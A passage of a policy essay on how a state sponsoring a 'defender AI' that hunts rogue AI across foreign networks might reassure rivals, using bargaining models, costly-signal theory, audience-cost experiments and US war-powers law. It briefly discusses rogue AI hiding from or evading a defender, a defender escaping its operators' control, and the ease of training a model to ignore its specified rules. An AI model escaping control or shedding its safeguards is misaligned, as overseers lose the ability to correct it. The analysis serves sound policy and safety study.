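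If *c* is 2 and *V* is 10, the rival can accept a 20% risk that the sponsor will change. If *V* is 100, it can accept only 2%. If the risk of a change is 5% a year, the total risk passes 20% after a little over four years, but 2% in less than five months.

A decisive strategic advantage makes both problems worse. It increases what a greedy sponsor could gain and what the rival could lose, and it leaves nobody able to punish the sponsor afterwards. Yoder's third condition then fails, and the rival has to rely on arrangements the sponsor made earlier and cannot undo.

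If Fearon is right about nuclear retaliation, a defender AI would not give its sponsor such an advantage. But a rival may also see the defender as a sign that the sponsor leads in AI generally, and the rival may have to choose its response before it knows how large that lead will become.

### Honest reassurance is expensive

A state that intends to carry out a threat can often make it believable without giving up much. It can stake its reputation on the threat in public, and it loses that reputation only if it backs down. The weapons it buys to show resolve may also be useful in the war itself. For example, missiles bought to show that it would fight for an island also help it win the island. A bluffing state, by contrast, risks its reputation and spends money on missiles that it does not intend to use.

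States that want to reassure each other have fewer cheap options. A promise of peace, for instance, puts less of a leader's reputation at stake if voters approve of toughness towards the rival. Yoder examines the main gestures that scholars have proposed and finds that each can be costly even for a benign state. All of them have rough equivalents for a defender AI:

| Gesture | Cost to a benign state | Equivalent for a defender AI |
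|---|---|---|
| Cutting forces or passing up easy expansion | The state is weaker against third parties. | Barring the defender from some systems gives rogue AI places to hide. |
| Arms control | Inspection exposes weaknesses, and the terms must favour the rival, because a greedy state would also accept terms that favoured itself. | Details given to inspectors could help a rogue AI to evade the defender. |
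| Buying only defensive weapons | The state gives up offensive weapons that may protect it more efficiently. | A system that detects rogue AI but cannot disable it may be too weak. |
| Economic ties | The state must depend on the rival more than the rival depends on it. | If the defender runs partly in the rival's data centres, the rival can switch it off. |
| Supporting international institutions | The state pays for benefits that others might have provided anyway. | The sponsor pays for a monitoring centre that also protects countries that contribute nothing. |

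A benign state would give up nothing by buying only defensive weapons if those weapons were also the most efficient and looked different from offensive ones. But many greedy states would then do the same, so rivals would learn little about a state's motives from what it bought.

These losses help greedy states pass as benign. In an earlier example, a benign sponsor gained 3 from its rival's tolerance and a greedy one gained 10. A limit on the defender that made a greedy sponsor lose 11 would separate the two, if a benign sponsor accepted it. But if the same limit let so many rogue AIs survive that the benign sponsor lost 4, neither would accept it. The benign sponsor might then offer a weaker limit under which it lost 2. If a greedy sponsor lost 7 under this limit, it would make the same offer and still have a net gain of 3.

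Reassuring a rival may take less sacrifice with a defender AI than with an army. A state that cuts its army becomes weaker against third parties that may not threaten the rival, so the rival has little reason to care. But a rogue AI can threaten both sides. If the rival insists on limits that cripple the defender, the rival will also suffer from the rogue AIs that survive, so it has some reason to ask for looser limits.

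A rival may still ask for too much. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States could make binding commitments about its AI, adversaries might press it to make unreasonable ones. They consider respect for sovereignty a reasonable demand and recommend research on commitments that would be useful only for meeting reasonable demands. A sponsor can't easily tell a frightened rival from one that is pretending to be frightened to win concessions, so it may withhold reassurance even where it would work.

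### Which issue explains an action?

A rival also needs to know why a state acted as it did. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could have at least four motives: natural resources, regional military power, control of maritime trade and national identity. The United States has little interest in the islands there, so if China wants them for their resources or out of national feeling, its push reveals little about how it will treat the United States elsewhere. If China wants control of trade routes, the United States has much more reason to worry. Yoder compares the problem to an equation with two unknowns, because the United States doesn't know what China wants on the issues that matter most to Washington or how much China cares about those issues compared with others.

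A greedy state can exploit this uncertainty by blaming its hostile acts on an issue the rival cares little about. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany told Britain and France that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.

States that are bargaining, by contrast, often have reason to be honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they value most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

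When a defender AI enters a rival's network, its sponsor may be hunting a rogue AI, stealing commercial secrets, gathering intelligence or preparing for war. Every sponsor will say it is only hunting a rogue AI, and sometimes this will be true even of a greedy sponsor. Governments have made similar claims about missile defences, which they said were for use against some third country.

Suppose the rival's territory has 100 networks, 30 of which contain a rogue AI. A benign sponsor's defender enters only those 30, while a greedy sponsor's defender also enters 10 others to spy. If the rival starts with a 0.5 probability that the sponsor is benign and then finds the defender in a particular network, its estimate falls only to 30/70, or 0.43. The rival would learn much more if it could tell whether that network had contained a rogue AI. If it had, the estimate would stay at 0.5, and if not, the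 rival would know that the sponsor was greedy. A benign sponsor should therefore want the rival to be able to detect rogue AI independently, though a greedy sponsor might plant false traces.

The same uncertainty can make a benign state look hostile. In the late nineteenth century, the United States clashed with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the Americans than to the British. Once these were settled in America's favor, the two countries largely agreed on the broader questions that remained. Likewise, a sponsor that ruthlessly pursues rogue AI across a rival's commercial networks might have no hostile intentions toward the rival's government.

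Cooperation is also hard to interpret. Kydd suggested that states could build trust through a trade treaty before moving on to a security treaty. Yoder objects that a state's goals may be compatible with its rival's on one issue but not on another. A sponsor that behaves well in a rival's hospital networks may have shown only that it doesn't want anything from hospitals.

### Can anyone know another state's intentions?

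Some scholars see these obstacles as only part of a deeper problem. John Mearsheimer, a leading offensive realist, said in a 2006 interview, *Conversations in International Relations*, that other states' future intentions are "simply unknowable". He grants that adversaries can cooperate and even become friends. But because no higher authority can rescue a state that trusts the wrong neighbour, he thinks each state must compete for power. He also said it would be fatal to his theory if anyone showed that states can communicate their intentions to each other.

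Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, reviews the evidence a state might use to judge another state's intentions in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Even in democracies, only a few people know about plans to use force, and they keep them secret. Knowing a state's general goals helps little, because a state that wants only security may seek it by eliminating its rivals. Rosato adds that scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance in Europe. Past behaviour is a guide only if the leader, the leader's goals, domestic politics and the international situation have all stayed the same. Rosato considers future intentions even harder to judge, and concludes that conflict between the United States and a fully risen China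 is virtually inevitable.

*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) responded to a longer article by Rosato on the same theme. Optimists such as Glaser and Kydd expect benign states to find a credible signal, as they do in Kydd's model. Kydd wrote in his 2005 book that signals that separate benign states from greedy ones "will always be available", and that if reassurance fails, the natural interpretation is that at least one side was greedy. Yoder's argument casts doubt on this, because reassurance may also fail when every signal strong enough to work would leave a benign state too exposed.

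In *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that Western Europe and Japan had not armed or allied against the United States, by far the strongest power, because they were confident that it had no ambitions that could lead to war with them. China was less sure of American motives and was building up its forces. Glaser rejected other scholars' view that American power alone explained Europe's inaction by making resistance hopeless. He replied that a more unified Europe had the resources to compete and would have had reason to use them against a hostile America. His example shows that great power need not alarm states that trust the motives behind it, but the states that trusted the United States were mostly its long-standing allies. The sponsor of a defender AI most needs to convince states that, like China, are unsure of its motives.

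The end of the Cold War involved real rivals, but scholars disagree about what it showed. Mearsheimer's interviewers argued that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gradually reassured the West by cutting forces suited to a surprise attack. Mearsheimer answered that the West relaxed because Soviet power was collapsing. Rosato argued in a 2021 book that the two superpowers still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage as the Cold War ended.

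#### The assumptions that divide them

The dispute is partly about how certain a state needs to be. Mearsheimer assumes that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. Glaser and Kydd can accept this, because in their theories a state acts on its best estimate. Mearsheimer's worry is stronger when a mistake could be fatal. In the formula *p* ≤ *c*/*V*, the acceptable risk approaches zero as *V* grows, so a state that could lose everything has to be almost certain. The optimists' approach would therefore be more likely to work for a defender AI that could do only limited damage than for one that could disable a whole country.

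The two sides also disagree about whether intentions last. Kydd's model assumes they do, whereas Rosato expects leaders and circumstances to change. The type-shift model puts Rosato's objection into the optimists' terms by replacing his claim that nobody can know future intentions with a probability that the sponsor will change. That probability may or may not be too high for reassurance to work.

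Another assumption is that offence and defence look different, which is what Jervis's test checks. Mearsheimer thinks they are too hard to tell apart in practice, and Rosato notes that governments failed to do so at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. A hunter/killer AI strengthens the pessimists' case because its offensive and defensive uses are also hard to tell apart.

Glaser's theory prescribes how a rational state should act toward a rational adversary. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, objects that the first states to follow this advice would live among others that behave recklessly, so they might need to seek more power to protect themselves. He also thinks a rational state should seriously consider preventive war against a rising power that might one day try to dominate. A rival that followed this reasoning might attack a defender project even if the rival thought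 the project's current sponsor was probably benign.

### Uncertainty can lower the bar

Patell and Guest accept much of the pessimists' case. They think their proposed measures would probably not completely reassure adversaries who were sure that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and would want to trample them with it. But they think the United States will probably face a much less demanding situation. Adversaries may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain it, or that the United States would abuse it. The United States would then only need to keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a war.

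A rival's doubt about whether the sponsor will gain an advantage could make reassurance easier, as some invented figures show. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the sponsor gained an advantage and abused it, but only 10 if the rival attacked first. It then attacks if it puts the risk of abuse above 10%. If the rival is certain the sponsor will gain the advantage, the sponsor has to bring the perceived chance that it would abuse it down to 10%. Now suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the sponsor will get it, which makes a combined chance of 15%. Even if the rival sees a 60% chance that the sponsor would abuse the advantage, the total risk is only 9%, and the rival does not attack.

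Patell and Guest's reply is about powerful AI in general, and it is weaker for a defender AI. A defender could do serious harm without giving its sponsor control of the world. Once the defender is in use, the rival will also have fewer doubts about what it can do. A public victory over a rogue AI would prove that the defender works, but also that it can find and destroy well-protected software on other people's machines. In the example, if the chance that the sponsor gains the advantage rose from 15% to 50%, the sponsor would have to reduce the perceived chance of abuse from 60% to 20% to keep the rival from attacking. A sponsor would therefore do well to strengthen its assurances before it demonstrates the defender's power.

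A rival may also act despite its doubts if it expects to lose the chance. If it can sabotage the defender this year but not next year, it cannot simply wait for better evidence. The sponsor can ease this pressure by leaving the rival a way to protect itself later.

Patell and Guest also argue that reassurance may not have to last for ever. If adversaries expect to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage, American restraint has to hold only until then. With a 5% annual risk that a benign sponsor turns greedy, the total risk over three years is about 14%. A rival that can accept a 20% risk and expects to have an equal defender within three years could therefore tolerate the wait. If the sponsor used its lead to stop the rival from catching up, the risk would keep growing and pass 20% in the fifth year.

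## Can a sponsor show good intent by spending resources?

If a rival doubts a sponsor's promises, the sponsor may try to win its trust by spending money. It could pay for an international centre that tracks rogue AI, or give the rival a large sum to protect its own networks. The rival then has to judge whether a sponsor with bad intentions would have spent the money too.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

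Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways in which leaders can make a commitment believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differ in both timing and conditions. A sunk cost falls now and does not depend on what the state does next, while a tied-hands cost falls later and only on a state that breaks its commitment. Treating timing and conditions as separate questions gives four combinations, shown here with an example of each for a defender AI:

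| | The sponsor pays whatever it does later | The final cost depends on what the sponsor does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The sponsor pays now** | *Sunk cost:* it makes a single large gift to a fund for victims of rogue AI. | *Reducible cost:* it deposits money that it gets back if the defender stays out of forbidden networks. |
| **The sponsor pays later** | *Instalment cost:* it agrees to run a monitoring centre for ten years. | *Tying hands:* its leaders make a public promise that would cost them votes if they broke it. |

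Most real signals work in more than one way. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an instalment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a base in Western Europe. Even mobilisation, the textbook sunk cost, has a second effect. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a state must pay for mobilising whatever happens, but mobilising also improves its chances in a war and so makes it more willing to fight. A sponsor's gift may also have effects beyond its cost, and the rival should judge those separately.

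### Why spending can work for threats

Slantchev (2014) gives a numerical example in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. A state is deciding whether to challenge an opponent. If the opponent resists, a tough state will fight and a weak one will back down. Either type gains 10 if it makes the challenge and the opponent gives way, and 0 if it makes no challenge. Suppose that mobilising reduces the tough state's payoff by 5 and the weak state's by 11. The tough state can still gain 5, but the weak one would lose 1 even if the opponent gave way. Only tough states therefore mobilise, so the opponent knows which type it faces.

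If mobilising costs the weak state only 7, it will sometimes bluff, but the signal is still useful. An opponent unsure enough to resist half of all challenges when mobilising is free resists only 15% of them at this cost, and the risk of war falls by 70%.

In Slantchev's figures, the signal is more expensive for the bluffer. Spending can also distinguish an honest state from a bluffer when both face the same price, if the honest state, which would really fight, values the disputed territory more and will therefore pay more to get it.

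### Why a greedy sponsor will pay more

With reassurance, the dishonest state usually has more to gain. Suppose that being tolerated is worth 5 to a benign sponsor, because its defender can then protect it from rogue AI. A greedy sponsor gets the same protection, worth 5, and another 4 from exploiting the rival, so being tolerated is worth 9 to it. The rival offers to tolerate any sponsor that first spends a certain sum:

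| Price of tolerance | Benign sponsor | Greedy sponsor | What payment tells the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pays and gains 2 | Pays and gains 6 | Nothing |
| 6 | Refuses, since it would lose 1 | Pays and gains 3 | The sponsor is greedy |
| 10 | Refuses | Refuses | Nobody pays |

There is no price that only the benign sponsor would pay. Both sponsors would pay any price below 5, but only the greedy one would pay between 5 and 9. A rival that understood this would withdraw its offer to anyone who paid 6, so the greedy sponsor would not pay that either.

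Patell and Guest prove a general version of this result for a state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In their model, the sponsor first decides whether to spend a sum *m*. The rival sees the decision and either attacks, which costs each side *c*, or waits. If it waits, the sponsor gains the advantage. Exploiting it is worth *V* to a greedy sponsor and nothing to a benign one. Now suppose that spending could separate the two, so that the rival waits if the sponsor spends and attacks if it does not:

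- A benign sponsor loses *m* if it spends and *c* if it does not, so it spends only if *m* is no more than *c*.
- A greedy sponsor ends up with *V* − *m* if it spends and −*c* if it does not, so it holds back only if *m* is at least *V* + *c*.

No sum meets both conditions, because *V* is greater than zero. In the example, *c* is 5 and *V* is 4, so the two limits are 5 and 9.

Patell and Guest then consider a more anxious greedy sponsor, which also suffers a loss if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might build powerful AI of its own. This does not make spending a credible signal, because a sponsor that has sunk its money can still exploit its advantage and avoid that loss. Any sum large enough to deter the greedy sponsor from paying would still deter the benign one.

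Fuerst's doctoral dissertation, *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (2010), had reached the same conclusion with a different model, in which a declining state can either attack a rising one or offer it a share of some disputed good. The declining state does not know how much stronger the other will become. Rising states that expect only a small gain in power would like to prove it by spending. But those that expect a large gain have even more reason to avoid an attack, so they can match any amount the others spend. In one numerical version, war would cost the rising state a tenth of the good's value and the declining state a fifth. The declining state makes a peaceful offer if the rising state already holds at least 70% of their combined power and so can gain at most another 30%. Otherwise it attacks, and spending by the rising state does not change this threshold.

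Fuerst also explains why the money would not restrain the spender afterwards. Suppose a country that others suspect of seeking nuclear weapons tries to prevent an attack by offering costly trade concessions. By the time it has the weapons, it has already paid for the concessions, so they don't affect whether it uses its new power. The same is true of a sponsor that makes a large gift before its defender is ready. Fuerst predicts that declining states will ignore such gifts, and that rising states making them probably have another motive, such as pleasing their own voters.

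This is awkward for sponsors because spending seems well suited to long rivalries in other ways. Yoder quotes Fearon's view that leaders find it hard to tie their hands over long periods because leaders and circumstances change, so sunk costs are "the only feasible options". The next government cannot take back money already spent, but it can still misuse the defender, and the sunk money gives it no reason not to.

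### Paying in instalments

In Patell and Guest's model, yearly payments are no better evidence of a sponsor's good intent than a single gift, because the sponsor owes them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

In practice, instalments may be worse. Quek distinguishes payments a state cannot escape from those it could later stop, and notes that a doubtful observer will discount the second kind. Suppose the sponsor of a defender AI agrees to pay 1 a year for four years. A benign sponsor expects to pay the full 4, but a greedy one that expects to be strong enough to attack after two years plans to stop then, so it expects to pay only 2. Even a greedy sponsor that kept paying would hardly notice the later instalments if AI had made it much richer by then, which is the power-shift problem again.

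Regular payments would not reliably solve the type-shift problem, even though each one comes from whoever is in power that year. A government that had turned greedy would have more reason to keep paying than its benign predecessor had. A missed payment would also be hard to interpret, because a benign government might have cut its budget.

People do seem to find costly signals somewhat more credible. In December 2017, Quek ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults, one for each kind of cost. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly".

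| Average rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |

A high sunk cost made the threat clearly more believable, but a low one did not help at all. For instalments, even the difference between a free signal and the most expensive one could have been due to chance. Quek takes this as a sign that people discount future costs. All of these participants were judging threats, where willingness to pay is better evidence of honesty than it is in reassurance. If they would judge reassurance the same way, a sponsor could win over a foreign public with a gift that should not persuade that public's government.

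### When spending could still inform

The negative result depends on the greedy sponsor valuing tolerance more than the benign one does. Suppose a benign sponsor also expects to gain 6 from years of cooperation with the rival, through shared warnings about rogue AI and safer trade, and that a greedy sponsor would lose these gains by attacking. Tolerance is now worth 11 to the benign sponsor and still 9 to the greedy one, so if a sponsor must spend 10 to be tolerated, only the benign one will find it worthwhile.

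This requires the greedy sponsor to place little value on cooperation, or to attack before gaining much from it. A patient greedy sponsor could collect most of the 6 first and exploit the rival afterwards, which would raise its valuation to almost 15. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the defender grows more powerful. If exploiting the rival were worth 100 rather than 4, cooperation would have to be worth more than 100 to the benign sponsor. Spending is therefore most likely to be informative when the defender could do only modest harm, which is also when the rival least needs reassurance.

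A gift could also show good intent if it hurt a greedy sponsor more than a benign one, as education is harder for less productive workers in Spence's job market. The benign sponsor in the example will give up at most 5 and the greedy one as much as 9, so the gift must hurt the greedy sponsor more than 1.8 times as much. Giving up computing power might meet this condition if a greedy sponsor needed all of its chips to prepare an attack. But a sponsor that could buy replacements would lose only their price, and losing money hurts both types about equally.

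In Kydd's model, benign states reveal themselves by taking a risk in a trial round. Fuerst counts this as a sunk cost, because it leaves the players' later power unchanged, so it seems to be a counterexample. Fuerst attributes the disagreement to the players' preferences. Kydd's greedy players value betrayal for its own sake, so they have less reason to imitate benign ones, whereas in Fuerst's model both kinds of rising state badly want to avoid an attack. Even in Kydd's model, a plain payment would not separate the types as the trial does, because being trusted by a benign partner in the main round is worth 2 to both types.

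Spending may also give a rival a little information about the sponsor's intent, even if it doesn't fully distinguish peaceful sponsors from hostile ones. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models encounters between successive generations, in which peaceful players sometimes send a costly reassurance after an alarming experience and hostile players sometimes copy them. If the cost is in a middle range, the message remains slightly persuasive despite the copying, and fewer conflicts begin. Even a small effect could matter to a rival that is already close to tolerating the defender. But sponsors that want publicity for their gifts face a risk. In the model, when such gestures may leak, they can create a public record of failed reconciliation, and the conflicts that do break out last longer.

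### Funding the rival's own defences

A grant for the rival's cyber defences is a better candidate for reassurance than a gift to charity, because it also makes the rival harder to attack, but a greedy sponsor may still make it. Suppose being tolerated by the rival is worth 5 to any sponsor, plus whatever a greedy sponsor could then take from the rival. If the grant costs 3 and the new defences reduce what the greedy sponsor could take from 4 to 1, tolerance is worth 6 to the greedy sponsor, which gains 3 after paying for the grant. The benign sponsor gains 2, so both make the grant. Even if the defences were perfect, tolerance would still be worth 5 to both, and both would make the grant. The grant could separate them only if it also prevented attacks that the greedy sponsor could have carried out without being tolerated.

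The rival may still be right to relax, because it has less to fear from a greedy sponsor. If better defences mean that, in the earlier calculation, it loses 2 instead of 8 by tolerating a greedy sponsor, it needs to be only 50% sure that the sponsor is benign, instead of 80%.

That benefit depends on what the money buys. Security software from the sponsor could contain a hidden way in, so the rival would do better to take cash and choose its own suppliers. The sponsor would then worry that the rival might spend the cash on attack tools. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) weighs a similar risk. It cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, a technology for keeping control over nuclear weapons, as a precedent for making the United States safer by making its competitor safer. But it cautions that helping to make Chinese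 AI safer could also help China advance its AI capabilities, and suggests that talks about risk management or incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. Such talks would probably reassure the rival much less than the grant, because they would give it little protection against a greedy sponsor's defender.

### Paying for safety work

A sponsor may also point to what it spends on testing its defender and keeping it under control. If it announces a safety budget of 6 but would have spent 5 anyway to protect itself from accidents, the signal has cost it only 1. A rival cannot see what the sponsor would have spent otherwise, though budgets from before the dispute would give it some idea.

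A greedy sponsor has the same reasons to pay for this work. It also wants protection from rogue AI, and it couldn't exploit anyone with a defender that had escaped its control. It may even spend more on control than a benign sponsor would, because a system that follows its operators' orders exactly is also a better weapon.

The work can still ease the rival's separate fear that the defender will escape, if the sponsor shares the results. It is evidence of the sponsor's intentions only if a greedy sponsor would have skipped it. For example, engineers could train the defender to refuse an order to attack the rival's power grid and let the rival check that it does.

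## Can a sponsor bind itself not to misuse its defender?

Once a sponsor has made a gift, it loses nothing more by misusing its defender. It would be more restrained if it arranged to lose something only after misuse, for example by staking its reputation on a public promise or leaving valuable property with a third party. These arrangements work mainly by changing how a greedy sponsor behaves, and they need not reveal which sponsors are greedy.

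In the earlier example, the rival's tolerance was worth 5 to any sponsor, and exploiting the rival was worth another 4 to a greedy one. Suppose the sponsor would lose 6 as a penalty for exploiting the rival. A benign sponsor accepts the penalty because it never expects to incur it. A greedy sponsor also accepts it, to win the rival's tolerance, but then leaves the rival alone because exploitation would gain it 4 and lose it 6. Since both types accept, the rival can't tell which type it faces, but neither will exploit it. The penalty would also restrain a benign sponsor that later turned greedy, if it was still in force.

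Patell and Guest show that a penalty at least as large as the gain from exploitation can restrain both greedy and benign sponsors. The penalty can reveal which type a sponsor is only if a greedy sponsor would rather be attacked now than hold an advantage it never uses, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up. If the sponsor loses 5 in an attack, revealing its type requires a penalty of at least 9, and the greedy sponsor must expect to lose at least 5 by leaving its advantage unused. A benign sponsor would not give up 9 to win the rival's tolerance, but it can accept a penalty of 9 that it never expects to incur.

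A sponsor that exploits its rival may also escape punishment. If it is punished only half the time, the forfeit must exceed 8 to outweigh a gain of 4. If AI raises the gain to 40, the forfeit must exceed 80.

### Public promises and audience costs

A president could promise on television that the defender will never enter the rival's military networks. Breaking the promise might then lose the president votes and make other governments less willing to believe the country. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs.

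Experiments on voters, reviewed in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025), have had mixed results on whether broken promises of peace carry such a cost. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that Americans think worse of a president who enters a conflict after promising to stay out, and Quek (2017) found much the same. But when Takei and Philip Paolino repeated the 2015 experiment in 2023, they did not find this effect. Yoder adds that the two experiments that found an effect described a crisis in which promises accompanied threats, so they are a poor guide to reassurance over many years.

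Voters can punish misuse of a defender AI only if they hear about it, and a covert intrusion may never become public. If one did, the government would say it had been chasing a rogue AI. Kydd once suggested that leaders could bind themselves more firmly by publicly adopting a pacifist ideology, but Yoder objects that this would also restrain them against hostile third parties. A sponsor that renounced all intrusions into foreign computers would have the same problem, because it could no longer pursue rogue AI abroad.

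Foreign audiences may be more dependable. In May 2024, Takei had 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. All of them then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments. News of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by only 0.16. The share of people inclined to believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, though Japan's fall could have been due to chance.

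If other publics react as Americans did, a sponsor that breaks its word will lose the most credibility with its rivals and the least with its allies. That weakens the penalty, because a rival has little cooperation left to withhold. Yoder doubts that an adversary would punish the dishonesty in addition to responding to the hostile act. Allies could do more harm by leaving, but only if the sponsor needs them, they can manage without its protection, and they object to what it did. Allies that share the sponsor's fear of the rival might not object.

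The damage in Takei's experiment was also narrow, so people who stop believing a government may still work with it. On four other measures, such as willingness to work with the country's government, only three of eight results showed a significant loss, and China fared no worse than Japan.

A good record may help more than a bad one hurts. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants imagined that China was demanding recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan, and was promising peaceful relations if the United States agreed. The researchers varied which country had the stronger forces in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more. The table gives the average effects on two five-point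 scales:

| | Belief in China's promise of restraint | Belief in China's threat |
|---|---|---|
| **China has the stronger forces** | −0.18 | +0.40 |
| **China kept its earlier agreement** | +0.34 | No clear effect |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so, as the power-shift problem would suggest. A record of restraint more than offset the promise's lost credibility and made people about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. A sponsor could therefore benefit from years of careful conduct before its defender becomes powerful. But China had only regional superiority in the experiment. Takei also points out that the China with the bad record had behaved more aggressively, so the broken agreement may not explain the whole difference.

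A rival can't learn from any of these surveys whether the sponsor would lose more than 8 by breaking a promise, let alone more than 80. Patell and Guest expect audience costs to shrink as the sponsor's lead grows, because other states would lose the means to punish it. They think some audience costs would remain, since a country might prefer being prosperous and admired to ruling a resentful world, but probably not enough to make a promise believable on their own.

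### Do leaders tie their hands at all?

Much of the theory of tied hands comes from Thomas Schelling's work on the Cold War. In his account, the small American force in West Berlin made the US promise to defend the city believable, because the deaths of those soldiers would have drawn the United States into war. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that this account is false, and that leaders of the period left themselves a way out of their commitments because they dreaded being dragged into the wrong war.

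His argument concerns promises to fight. A promise not to attack cannot drag anyone into a war, so leaders have less reason to avoid it. But the sponsor of a defender AI has a similar fear that a rogue AI will settle in the networks it has promised never to enter, so it will want an exception for emergencies. A greedy sponsor will want one too, so the wording of the exception, and who decides when it applies, may matter more to the rival than the promise.

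Leaders have made public promises of restraint before. President Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba helped to end the missile crisis of 1962. But such promises do not always last. Cebul and colleagues describe how the Libyan leader Muammar al-Gadhafi obtained American assurances about regime change before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011 the United States, under a different president, intervened militarily against his government. They also describe Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and bound Germany into a web of treaties. His restraint helped to delay an alliance between Russia and France for several decades, but his successors undid his work.

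### Requiring other people's consent

A law can outlast the leader who proposed it and can require people outside the government to agree before the defender is used against a foreign state. Patell and Guest find large gaps in what American law now requires.

Congress has the formal power to take the country to war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking it. Under the War Powers Resolution they must report such an attack within 48 hours and normally end it within 60 days. The government argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. It argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

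Some reform bills would not cover a defender AI. One from 2014 applied only to combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. An AI system could disable a power grid in minutes without any soldier taking part. To reassure a rival, a law would have to define the forbidden act by its effects, not by how long it lasts or who carries it out.

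Covert action is a more likely route to misuse. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins, but in "extraordinary circumstances" can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress and keep renewing that limit. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that means. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline, ending the renewals and informing more committees. They would also stop the defence secretary from restricting reports on secret AI-derived weapons to a handful of legislators.

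Because a legislature cannot vote every time a rogue AI moves to a new computer, it could give the defender standing permission to erase confirmed copies from foreign civilian machines, with public notice within a day. It could require a separate vote before the defender enters another state's military or energy networks. Waiting for that vote would slow a benign sponsor somewhat. A greedy government would have to persuade the legislature or deceive it, and either would involve people who might refuse or reveal the plan. The law would restrain such a government much less if its party held a loyal majority or if most legislators wanted to hurt the rival.

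A later government can repeal a law or leave a treaty, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It usually has to do so in public, which gives the rival some warning, but the warning is useful only while the rival can still protect itself. New laws can also alarm the rival at first. Patell and Guest note that new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that the government expects to have some soon.

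The sponsor could also publish the rules that the defender itself should follow. AI developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how they intend a system to behave. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. Their proposal includes a public procedure for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes a safeguard, and strict limits on who can use a version without safeguards. However, training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour a specification describes, and anyone who holds a copy of the system can cheaply train it to ignore some of its rules. For now, publishing the rules mainly makes a breach easier to recognise and more embarrassing. The sponsor would therefore still be relying on audience costs, and AI companies have dropped public safety commitments before.

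### Limits on the defender at home

The rival can also watch how the sponsor uses the defender in its own country. A government's choices at home reveal something about its foreign aims if the two tend to be correlated. Between 1985 and 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and eased restrictions on the emigration of Soviet Jews. Both steps increased Western trust in Soviet intentions, even though they didn't remove any missiles.

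Domestic reforms require less trust than concessions to a rival. In Kydd's model, a benign player needs some trust before it will risk cooperating, but the benefits and drawbacks of a domestic reform depend much less on what the rival does. A sponsor could therefore require a court warrant before the defender enters a citizen's computer, and publish the number of searches each year, even if it expected nothing in return. It could also start with a large reform. If it refused such reforms, it could not plausibly claim to fear being cheated.

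Adopting these limits would still be only modest evidence that a sponsor was benign. Suppose that 60% of benign sponsors and 30% of greedy ones would adopt them. A rival that initially put the probability that the sponsor was benign at 0.5 would raise it to 0.67, which is below the 0.8 it needed in the earlier example. The real difference between the two types might be smaller, because a government can respect its own citizens' privacy and still spy freely on foreigners. A limit that also protected foreign residents and foreign-owned companies inside the country would therefore be stronger evidence than one that protected only voters.

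A safeguard that reassures one rival may also mean little to another. During the Cold War, American officials were reassured when right-wing dictators crushed communist movements, because it suggested that those governments would side with Washington. A rival that closely monitors its own population might not see court warrants as a sign of anything. Misuse at home would probably be easier to interpret, since a government that turned its defender on domestic opponents would show that it was willing to use the system for more than hunting rogue AI.

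### Leaving something valuable with a third party

In escrow, an independent third party holds property and returns it only if the owner meets agreed conditions. Escrow is the clearest example of a reducible cost, and it does not rely on the sponsor's voters caring about the rival or on foreign governments organising a punishment. Patell and Guest consider it one of the more promising ways to make restraint believable, though they call it speculative and far outside normal national security policy. They identify three difficulties with it.

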